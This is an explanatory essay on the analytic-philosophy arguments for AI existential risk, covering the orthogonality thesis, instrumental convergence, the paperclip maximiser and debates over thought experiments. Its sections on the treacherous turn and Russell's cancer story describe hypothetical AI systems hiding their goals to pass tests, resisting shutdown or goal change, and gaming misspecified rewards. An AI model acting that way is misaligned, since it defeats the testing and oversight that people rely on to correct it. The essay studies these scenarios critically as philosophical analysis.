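# Analytic philosophy's style of argument in the case for AI risk

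## What the analytic style is and how it came to AI risk

Over the past 25 years, some philosophers, and later some prominent computer scientists, have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. They describe two ways this could happen. People might misuse AI or have an accident with it, for instance in making a biological weapon, or an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with human interests and escape human control. Loss of control gets more attention in the literature, and the philosophical argument is mostly about it.

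*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out the usual reasoning step by step. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do, as King Midas found with his wish when his food turned to gold. Whatever goal the machine ends up with, staying in operation and gathering resources will help it reach that goal. A machine that can improve its own design might quickly become far more intelligent than any human. When its makers notice it doing the wrong thing and try to correct it or switch it off, it has reason to resist, and by then it can outplan them. No such machine existed when philosophers began to reason this way, so they had to rely on argument instead of observation. People still disagree about whether the result is armchair speculation or ordinary philosophical rigour.

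Writers use "existential" in different senses. Swoboda and colleagues found people on both sides of the debate treating "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" as near synonyms, and proposed reserving "existential" for extinction. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and a dystopia from which humanity never recovers. The definition matters for AI because an outcome in which humans survive but lose all say over their future could count as existential only in Ord's wider sense.

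### How analytic philosophers argue

Analytic philosophy is the tradition that grew out of the work of Gottlob Frege, Bertrand Russell, G. E. Moore and Ludwig Wittgenstein, and it dominates philosophy departments in the English-speaking world. Its members stress precision and clarity, yet Jeuk notes in *What is Analytic Philosophy?* that the tradition itself is surprisingly hard to define. Its methods are easier to recognise. An analytic philosopher defines the important terms, writes out the premises so that a critic can see which one to attack, and then looks for counterexamples, often hypothetical ones.

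Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford, argued skilfully from invented cases. He used one, which he called Depletion, against the principle that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains the case. A community decides to use up certain resources instead of conserving them. For about two centuries people live slightly better than they would have under conservation, and for many centuries after that they live much worse. The choice seems plainly wrong. But conservation would have changed when people conceived their children, and eventually entirely different people would have been born. Those who live badly under Depletion would never have existed under conservation. If their lives are still worth living, Depletion hasn't made things worse for any of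 them.

So the principle implies that nobody did wrong, but most readers think that somebody did. Most philosophers have concluded that at least one of the intuitions involved must be false, and they most often reject the principle. It makes no difference to this argument whether any community ever faced Parfit's choice, because the principle covers every possible act and one possible exception is enough to refute it. Claims about AI risk are mostly about what will probably happen, and an imagined case doesn't automatically count for or against a probability.

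Three terms from logic and probability recur below. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone with a credence of 0.1 in a claim thinks it is 10 percent likely.

One objection to the AI-risk case shows how an argument can be valid without being sound. Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts from the harm that AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues restate this complaint as an explicit argument. The first premise is that such talk has certain effects, including more hype and investment and a public debate dominated by technology executives. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows, so the argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues question both premises. Investment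 in generative AI did soar, to $25.2 billion in the figure they cite, but they find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the rise, and they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also doubt that more investment would have to draw effort away from present problems. Writing the argument out doesn't settle these questions, but it makes clear which facts both sides need to check, and the same method can be applied to arguments from either side.

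### Oxford

Parfit gave later writers a subject as well as a method. According to the University of Oxford's *The Man from All Souls*, people credit him with opening up a field of inquiry into unborn populations and what the living owe them. He also compared peace, a war that kills almost everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He judged the difference between the two wars to be much greater than that between peace and the lesser war, because survivors could still have a long and good future. Anyone who accepts that judgement has a reason to treat extinction as a separate problem from other disasters.

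Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had also studied physics and computational neuroscience, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money from the entrepreneur James Martin. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that when Anders Sandberg joined as a researcher in January 2006, he and Bostrom were both lodgers in Parfit's house, though this is only weak evidence that Parfit influenced them. In its early years FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became its main focus later, partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general. Sandberg (2024) relates in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the chapter on AI grew too large and became a separate book, the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014).

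Bostrom and his colleagues took up a worry that others already had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, was already writing about superintelligent machines, and he spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008. Sandberg says FHI's contribution was to formalise ideas that a small community had been discussing, by naming and defining them and defending them in academic journals.

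Toby Ord, who had moved from computer science to philosophy, became a senior researcher at FHI. He and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, had helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) presented existential risks, including AI, to a general audience. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defended longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

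MacAskill was on the staff of a separate Oxford body, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in 2018. Vivalt, a later director, notes in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that Hilary Greaves was its founding director. GPI kept closer to academic philosophy than FHI did. Niel Bowerman, once FHI's assistant director, told Ough that FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world", while the Faculty of Philosophy wanted papers in prestigious journals. GPI's publication list includes many such papers, in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Philosophical Studies* among others. Several develop the case for AI risk or address a part of it, such as how to build an agent that will let people shut it down. Others criticize it. David Thorstad, who wrote against the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence, was also a member of GPI.

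Both bodies have since closed, FHI on 16 April 2024 and GPI at the end of July 2025. The Faculty of Philosophy had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy for FHI's closure. Ough heard the same complaint, as well as one that Bostrom had neglected relations with the university.

### The vocabulary and the four forms of argument

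The Oxford case relies heavily on three terms. One is misalignment, which means that an AI system has goals or behaviour that its developers or users did not intend and would not want. Some authors apply the word to a system's goals and others to its behaviour, but all the definitions are broad. Thorstad (2026) observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system which set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Showing that misalignment is likely is therefore not enough to show that it is dangerous.

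The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, has offered a common reassurance about AI, saying in an interview that she does not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence alone cannot guarantee that it would care. Mitchell could still be right about the systems people actually build, because the thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how common they will be.

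Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources. In 2012, Bostrom argued that certain means would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A reader can accept that resources are useful for nearly everything and still ask how much an agent would sacrifice to get them.

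Philosophers have made the case for AI risk in four main ways. One is through thought experiments, which are imagined cases that test a claim, illustrate it or draw out an intuition. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is the best-known example. In another, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run its trials.

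They also make mere-possibility arguments, going from "this could happen" to "we should act on it" without showing that the event is likely enough to matter. For example, someone might argue that because a future AI could hide its real goals until nobody could stop it, governments should restrict such systems now.

Premise decomposition is a more exacting method, in which the philosopher splits a claim into steps, gives each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplies the probabilities. Joe Carlsmith uses six steps in his report for the funder Open Philanthropy, starting with the feasibility of powerful AI agents by 2070 and ending with an existential catastrophe.

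Finally, there is reasoning from expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Applied to AI, the argument is that the future might hold so many good lives that even a tiny reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe would be worth more than a large and certain benefit today. It builds on Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which is about existential risk in general. Bostrom argued that, on a view that adds up everyone's welfare, each delay in settling the universe loses an enormous amount of value, but extinction would lose all of it, so safety should come before speed.

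### Evidence of other kinds

A flaw in these arguments would not by itself refute the case for AI risk, because parts of that case use a different style of argument.

Thorstad describes several machine-learning experiments in which a system learned something other than what its trainers intended. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Experiments also bear on misuse. Swoboda and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which a drug-design system produced thousands of candidate chemical weapons after its users reversed its purpose. All these behaviours really occurred, but it still takes an argument to get from them to human extinction, and that argument usually relies on the philosophers'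 premises.

Forecasters extend trends, as Bostrom did in a paper that predates FHI, where he estimated from the growth of computing power that hardware sufficient for human-level AI would arrive between 2004 and 2024. Sandberg notes that this method depends on a guess about how much computation a brain performs and can fail if better algorithms reduce the need for hardware. FHI also surveyed AI researchers about when they expected machines to match people and found little consensus, though the predicted dates have tended to move closer in later surveys. Unlike a thought experiment, a forecast of this sort can be checked against events when its date arrives.

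Scenario writers tell stories about how events might unfold. Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, for instance, describes a range of futures with AI, from utopias to dystopias. Such stories resemble thought experiments but serve a different purpose. Parfit included in Depletion only the few features relevant to his principle, whereas detail is what makes a scenario interesting, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

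Scientists have also warned about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. That year, leading researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction risk. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has published his own warnings. A layperson who takes these warnings seriously is trusting the judgement of people who know how the systems work. Such trust is reasonable in many fields, but expert judgement is weaker support here than an engineer's judgement about a bridge, because no expert has yet seen an AI catastrophe on this scale. These scientists often explain their fears with the philosophers' arguments. The story about cancer, for example, comes from a book by Russell, a computer scientist.

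## What thought experiments can and cannot show

An imagined case can serve at least four purposes, and the famous cases about AI usually serve more than one. It can refute a general claim by supplying a counterexample, as Parfit's Depletion does. It can illustrate a mechanism by showing how one event would lead to another. It can draw out an intuition that the reader has never put into words. People also use imagined cases to forecast, treating the events in the story as a guide to what will happen.

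Forecasting from an imagined case sometimes works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes how Simon Stevin, an early modern engineer, worked out whether a chain laid over a frictionless wedge would slide. He imagined adding links until the chain formed a closed loop around the wedge. If the loop slid at all, it would slide forever, and perpetual motion is impossible, so the chain must stay where it is. The physicist Ernst Mach thought that cases like this succeed because they draw on "instinctive knowledge" from past experience. But the Roman poet Lucretius used the same method to argue that space is infinite. If space had an edge, he reasoned, someone could throw a spear at it, and whether the spear flew through or bounced back, there would have to be more space beyond. He overlooked the possibility that space is finite but has no edge, like the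 circumference of a circle. People have experience of chains and slopes, but nobody has any of superintelligent machines, so forecasts about them resemble Lucretius's argument more than Stevin's.

In *Reconsidering a transplant*, a paper on personal identity, Beck (2016) argues that thought experiments have real force only when they refute a theory. A story that fits a theory illustrates it, but the story also fits every rival theory that allows the same events, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. Beck also argues that a single case could never establish that something is necessarily true, though some philosophers think our reactions to a case can do so.

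### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He warned against assuming that such a mind would have human motives. He thought it "perfectly possible" that its sole goal would be to make as many paperclips as it could, and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he imagined that this might happen because a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing the goal system, leading the machine to turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

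As an argument about intelligence and goals, the case runs as follows:

1. There could be a superintelligent agent whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.
2. That is not a good goal, since it gives no weight to anything that people value.
3. If great intelligence guaranteed good goals, no such agent could exist.

Conclusion: great intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

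The argument is valid. The third premise only spells out what "guarantee" means, and few people would dispute the second, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the first. Someone who believes that any sufficiently intelligent mind would see how little paperclips matter will deny that the agent is possible, and describing it vividly gives them no reason to change their mind. The first premise therefore needs an argument of its own, which Bostrom supplied nine years later.

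Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build such a system. Its three premises would be equally true whether half of the superintelligent systems people are likely to build had goals of this kind or only one in a billion did, so the argument can't help anyone choose between those estimates. Bostrom's paper doesn't give a probability either. Just before the paperclip sentence, he writes that there is "nothing implausible" about a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity. Together, the two cases show that a superintelligence is not bound to rebel or to be good.

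The story about the programmers instead illustrates how a system could end up with a goal that nobody wanted. To turn it into a forecast, one would need to know how often teams make mistakes of that size, whether they would notice in time, and whether superintelligent systems will get their goals directly from programmers at all. Today's leading systems acquire most of their behaviour through training on data and feedback.

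People now tell the paperclip story mainly as a warning against building superintelligent machines, but Bostrom drew a different lesson in 2003. He argued that superintelligence could help protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology, and concluded that the overall risk seemed smallest if people developed it with great care and as soon as possible. Whether the story supports haste or delay depends on further premises about how large the other risks are and how long careful development takes.

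### Bostrom's argument for orthogonality

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the first premise with the orthogonality thesis. He begins with the space of all possible minds, in which the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. Their personalities seem vastly different, but their brains were nearly identical in design. Evolution gave humans their interest in food, safety, children and reputation. An artificial mind needn't care about any of these for its own sake, and Bostrom finds it easy to conceive of one that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

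The argument depends mainly on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as, roughly, the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent can use this skill to pursue any goal, so the skill itself doesn't rule out any particular goal. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

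An opponent could reply that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is truly worth doing, and that this would motivate it to act. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have disagreed, because he thought that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire. Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but argues that he doesn't need it. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent on their own, it might have desires strong enough to override them. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that it had nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

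Bostrom also borrows a case from Parfit. A man cares in the normal way about his future pleasures and pains, except those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but observes that the man could still be brilliant at planning. Bostrom can grant that a fully rational being would care about morality, and answer that a machine might be very powerful without being fully rational.

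All this is good support for the claim that a paperclip maximiser is possible in principle. In a footnote, Bostrom restricts the orthogonality thesis to logical possibility, which is much weaker than practical feasibility, and adds that it might not be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Elsewhere in the paper, however, he says that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That is a claim about engineering, and it doesn't follow from the thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often conflate the two kinds of claim. Its author accepts that Bostrom's arguments refute the idea that AI is guaranteed to behave morally, but thinks people are wrong to treat the thesis as evidence that hostile AI is likely, and that this may lead them to give work on AI too high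 a priority.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Defining intelligence as instrumental makes orthogonality easy to defend, but it may make the wider case for AI risk invalid. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. They think both premises are true when read charitably, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to an end that somebody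 else has set.

They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they doubt orthogonality, because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, decide that one is bad on ethical grounds, and change it. A machine that exceeded humans at nearly everything should be able to do this too.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that humans would lose control. The program AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it has no information about anything beyond the board and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, a Go-playing machine would have to consider things outside the game, such as its power supply, its opponents and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved version called AlphaGo+++. The standard argument requires it to realise that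 it can't win if it is turned off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it must never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why the machine could have the first two thoughts but not the others.

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge any change by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose the option that leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be to keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy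 every paperclip within reach unless the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The machine then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

He also thinks that Müller and Cannon's list conflates being able to consider a thought with coming to believe it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise isn't better, and a clever Go machine will reject the claim that it is. If "better" refers to some independent moral standard, the machine may agree that killing everyone violates that standard and still not care.

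Häggström himself points out that this reply fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that they all hold but can't rule it out. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't simply see that another goal was worthier, Häggström replied that a machine which did so could never have had paperclips as its final goal. He concedes that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that goals of this fixed kind are possible.

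Häggström has the stronger argument on one important point. Müller and Cannon show that a superintelligence would be able to question its goals, but not that it would be disposed to replace them with humane ones. A machine also wouldn't need to excel at ethics to escape human control, since being much better than people at strategy might be enough. Müller and Cannon consider whether a machine might have moral insight without any motivation to follow it, and reply that this assumption would need its own defence. That is fair, but their opponents need to claim only that insight doesn't always bring motivation.

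Müller and Cannon make a stronger point when they ask what kind of agent the argument is about. Human goals are often vague and changeable. Bostrom himself wrote in 2003 that humans might not have a top goal at all, and he argued only that a superintelligence with a definite, clearly identified goal would keep it. It is unclear whether the most capable AI systems will have such a goal. Müller and Cannon conclude that very capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly, and they acknowledge that they could be wrong about the standard argument.

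A repaired version of the argument would still show little about how likely the risk is. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a short summary on the forum LessWrong, Cannon concludes that a superintelligence is possible and "might" have a goal at odds with human existence. Häggström reads "risk" as any probability above zero, so doubts about objective morality make the risk smaller without removing it. He adds that he doesn't mean a tiny probability. His own estimate for the next hundred years is near the 10 percent that Ord suggests, but he bases it on a book-length discussion of other considerations.

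### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's most elaborate story comes from *Superintelligence*, an excerpt of which appeared as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014). In the story, AI systems gradually take over driving trucks and controlling military drones. Fatal accidents become rarer as the systems become more intelligent, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Bostrom remarks drily that this conclusion rests on "science, data, and statistics, not armchair philosophizing". Then a research group tests a much more general system in a sealed environment. It becomes more cooperative as its intelligence grows, until the researchers let it out. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it begins to remake the world to suit its own goals. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

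The story mainly serves as a counterexample. It describes a system that behaves well in every test, and behaves better as it becomes more capable, but is not safe to release. Many people would infer from this evidence that the system must be safe. But a system with bad goals that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, so we would expect good behaviour from it as well as from a safe system.

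It also illustrates several ways this might happen. The AI might be biding its time. It might let itself be shut down after malfunctioning in some reassuring way, so that the engineers put more trust in the next system, which will have similar goals. The AI might not even plan to deceive anyone at first. An AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy could begin by being helpful and earning money, and only later become intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this more reliably.

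Testing is still useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before any tests an engineer has a credence of 0.5 that a system is safe, 0.4 that it is unsafe in a way the tests would reveal, and 0.1 that it is unsafe but would behave well throughout. If the system passes, the second possibility is eliminated, and the engineer's credence that the system is safe rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. More tests of the same kind can't raise it further, because a system that hides its goals would pass those too. If the engineer had started with 0.01 for successful concealment and 0.49 for visible faults, the ceiling would be about 0.98. The treacherous turn explains why there is a ceiling, but not how high it is, because that depends on how likely successful concealment was to begin with. The story gives no estimate of that likelihood. It assumes that the AI becomes good at hiding its goals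 before anyone catches it hiding them badly.

### Russell's cancer cure

Speed matters in Russell's story because someone dies of cancer every few seconds. Within hours of receiving its instructions, the system has read all the biomedical literature and thought of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds.

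Readers are horrified by this, although the system has not violated its literal instructions. The story draws out the intuition that people who ask for a cure also want many things they would never think to mention. It also illustrates what AI researchers call reward misspecification, in which a system optimises a stated target that leaves out part of what its designers care about. And it refutes the idea that a goal must be safe if it sounds benevolent.

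Russell's cancer story faces an objection from Thorstad if it is read as a forecast. A goal could clearly go badly wrong if programmers had to reduce it to one simple formula and write it into the machine, but Thorstad sees no reason to assume that a superintelligent system would understand morality or human instructions so crudely. When he put Russell's case to the language model GPT-4o, it refused to give anyone tumours and gave sensible moral reasons. Defenders of the story can reply that a system could understand what people want without aiming at it, as the orthogonality thesis would lead one to expect. That reply is fair, but it changes the explanation. The danger would now be that training had given the system a goal other than doing what people meant, rather than that the system took its instructions too literally, and the cancer story offers no reason to think that training would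 do this.

### The dispute over far-fetched cases

Philosophers debated the value of strange imagined cases long before anyone applied them to AI. In remark 350 of *Zettel*, a posthumous collection of his notes, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that it is as if our concepts involve "a scaffolding of facts". If we imagine certain facts to be different, we may no longer be able to imagine how to apply certain concepts. People learned to use words like "intelligent" and "want" among humans and animals, whose intelligence and wants come in familiar combinations. It isn't obvious how to apply those words to a machine that understands all of human literature, physics and politics but wants only paperclips. Müller and Cannon's objection can be read as an instance of this worry, since people who are intelligent in one of their two senses are usually intelligent in the other. One response is to drop these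 words and ask what a system would do, which is close to Bostrom's reason for defining intelligence so narrowly.

Kathleen Wilkes made a related complaint in her 1988 book on personal identity. Parfit and others had imagined people who split in two like amoebas. Wilkes objected that we can't say anything sensible about such people until we know how often they split, whether they can predict or prevent it, and how marriage or universities would work among them. She thought that once we try to fill in these details, the background becomes incomprehensible.

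Beck replies that the missing details matter only if the case is meant as evidence for a theory. A single clear instance is enough to refute one, so long as the thin description doesn't hide something impossible. If both are right within those limits, the paperclip maximiser works as a counterexample, because we can see that its goal is bad without knowing about its factories or rivals. But it is badly underdescribed as a prediction of human extinction. How the story would end depends on how quickly the machine gained its abilities, whether other systems of similar power existed, and what the people around it were doing.

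Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, called cases that work mainly by prompting a reaction "intuition pumps". According to *Real People* (2007), a blog post named after Wilkes's book, he thought they could lead people to premature conclusions and had skewed theorising about consciousness. One of his targets was Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees a red tomato, she seems to learn something new, which suggests that physics leaves something out. In Dennett's version, Mary is shown a bright blue banana and says at once that someone is tricking her, because her complete knowledge of colour already tells her what a yellow banana would look like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the second version is about as persuasive as the first, though more people resist its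 conclusion.

Readers can vary the details of the AI cases in the same way. They can give the paperclip machine a dozen equally capable rivals with different goals, limit its goal to exactly one thousand paperclips, or require the system in the cancer story to get a doctor's approval for each trial. Disaster will then seem less inevitable to some readers. Others will think of ways it could still happen, such as the machine endlessly checking whether it has really made a thousand. Either way, they learn which details produced their reaction and can ask whether real systems are likely to share them.

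The best-known defence of thought experiments comes from Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher. Gilfether explains in an honours thesis that Williamson regards them as valid arguments about counterfactual possibilities. In Williamson's view, they require no special faculty of philosophical intuition. A driver who thinks "if a child had stepped out just then, I would have hit her" is using the same ability as a philosopher who considers what would be true in an imagined case. These judgements can be wrong, like any ordinary judgement, but that is no reason to distrust all of them.

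This defence protects the AI cases from wholesale dismissal as fantasy, but it also exposes them to ordinary criticism, because each one becomes an argument with a premise about what is possible and a premise about what would happen if it came true. People judge the second kind of premise well when they have relevant experience, as drivers have of braking distances, but they have much less to go on when judging what a superintelligent machine would do. Even a correct judgement about what would happen doesn't show that the possibility is likely. A driver on an empty motorway can be right about what would have happened if a child had stepped out, even though there was hardly any chance of it.

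## Arguing from what is merely possible

A mere-possibility argument concludes that we should act on an outcome just because it could happen. The conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from the possibility alone, because countless terrible things could happen and nobody can prepare for them all. Philosophers worked out the main objections to this reasoning in the 2000s, in a debate about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Its enthusiasts promised immortality, while its opponents feared that self-copying machines would replace the human race.

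### Four kinds of possibility

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. One example is a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies in a table, which lists a sensible answer to everything that anyone might have said so far. Nobody could ever make one, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10<sup>400</sup> different strings of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in which to store the replies.

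Something is physically possible if the laws of nature permit it. A computer simulation of a whole human brain, accurate down to the single cell, is probably physically possible, since a brain is a physical system of limited size. Something is technically possible if people could build it with the knowledge and tools they have, and they can't yet build such a simulation. What is technically possible changes over time. A program that could beat the best human Go players was physically possible in 1990, but nobody knew how to write one until the 2010s.

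Something is epistemically possible for a person if nothing she knows rules it out. An engineer who has seen only good behaviour from an AI system may have to admit that, for all she knows, it is hiding its goals. She is describing a gap in her knowledge, and the system may be incapable of hiding anything.

Whatever people can build is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is also logically possible. Neither inference works in reverse. Because "could" and "might" serve for all four kinds, an argument can slide from one to another without anyone noticing:

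1. A machine that improves itself until nobody can control it could exist, since the idea contains no contradiction.
2. So somebody could build such a machine.
3. So, for all we know, somebody could build one within ten years.

Conclusion: governments should act now.

The second step doesn't follow from the first, because the first is about logic and the second is about engineering. The third may well be true, but only because people know so little about the next ten years, and the first two steps don't support it. The conclusion then needs a further premise about how likely the machine is or how little would be lost by acting. Sceptics sometimes make the opposite mistake and argue that because nobody knows how to build something, nobody ever will.

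The logician Alasdair Urquhart thought that philosophers of mind were too fascinated by far-fetched cases, such as a humanoid creature that forms by magic out of swamp matter. He thought that arguments from such cases can look powerful until someone counts the computing resources involved. A machine that always passes for human in conversation may exist mathematically, as the lookup table does, without being physically possible to build.

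In a handbook chapter on the time and memory that computations need, Urquhart describes a problem that can be solved in principle but not in practice. A mechanical procedure can decide whether any sentence in a certain formal language about whole numbers is true. But Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer proved that a circuit able to decide every sentence of up to 616 symbols would need at least 10<sup>123</sup> components, which would fill the known universe even if each were the size of a proton.

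Urquhart's complaint is a good reason to distrust any story in which an AI system foresees everything its opponents might do. It is a much weaker reason to distrust stories in which the system merely plans better than people do. For example, Urquhart describes a proof that the time needed to compute perfect play in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board, but chess programs can beat every human without playing perfectly.

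### Nordmann's "if and then"

In *If and Then*, Alfred Nordmann (2007), a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, accuses ethicists of a related trick. He first presented this criticism in March 2006 at an Oxford conference on life extension and human enhancement. He quotes Urquhart's complaint and adds that prophets of nanotechnology fail to separate what nature permits from what people can build. His targets include Bostrom and Ord.

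Nordmann objects to reasoning in which an ethicist begins with an "if" about some future technology and continues with a "then" that requires immediate attention. Something that looked improbable at the start of the sentence seems inevitable by the end. He calls this foreshortening the conditional.

Nordmann's clearest example is about immortality. He accepts that if people could ever become immortal, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality is murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that medical research can deliver immortality reasonably soon is complicit in murder. This version drops the "if", so a remote possibility now creates a duty to support the research. It also turns a question that people would have had to debate into a verdict. Nordmann doesn't attribute this verdict to anyone, but he quotes Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who sees no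 difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

A conditional can be true even if its "if" part is very unlikely. Anyone who wants to act on the "then" part must therefore give a separate reason to believe the "if" part. Nordmann makes three criticisms of ethicists who skip this step.

Nordmann accuses them of sleight of hand because they make a future seem probable without giving evidence for it. Sometimes it seems probable because they extend a trend. In 2002, patients who controlled a computer with brain signals could transmit 2 bits of information a minute, and by 2006 they could transmit 40. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, such devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that spelling out words by concentrating was not an early stage of transmitting thoughts,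 so no existing trend led from one to the other.

Sometimes a writer shifts the burden of proof instead. Nordmann's example is an argument about AI that Bostrom made in 2006. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He argued that anyone who pictured the world of 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption, so it was important to consider that people might build intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann thought Bostrom was inferring from a lack of certainty that the two outcomes were equally probable.

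That reading is uncharitable, since two assumptions can both be unwarranted without being equally likely, and Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility. His advice also looks sensible given how AI has developed. But the same reasoning would have favoured preparing for molecular factories that could make almost anything cheaply. Nordmann mentions people who wanted to reorganise the economy for these factories, which nobody has built. Because the reasoning supports both preparations equally, people can't use it to choose between them.

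Nordmann's second charge is that ethicists waste their limited moral attention. While ethicists debated machines that would read thoughts, surgeons were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors and severe depression but can also alter a patient's mood. Critics of AI-risk research similarly charge that it draws attention away from the harm AI does today.

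His last objection is that some of the questions make no sense. People can imagine playing the piano better, but Nordmann thinks they have no basis for judging an improved human species. He asks whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, or whether a crowd of them would start fighting one another. The objection has some force against confident claims about how good life would be for radically altered beings, but little against the fear of extinction, because nobody needs unfamiliar values to judge that it would be bad for everyone to die.

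In a footnote, Nordmann compares these cases with a forecast that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if global warming continues at its current pace. This is also a conditional about an alarming future, but he doesn't think people foreshorten it. They have asked whether the trend will continue and whether anyone can stop it, rather than working out an ethics for life under water. They can answer those questions only by studying the present and the past, and foreshortening a conditional means, in part, skipping that study.

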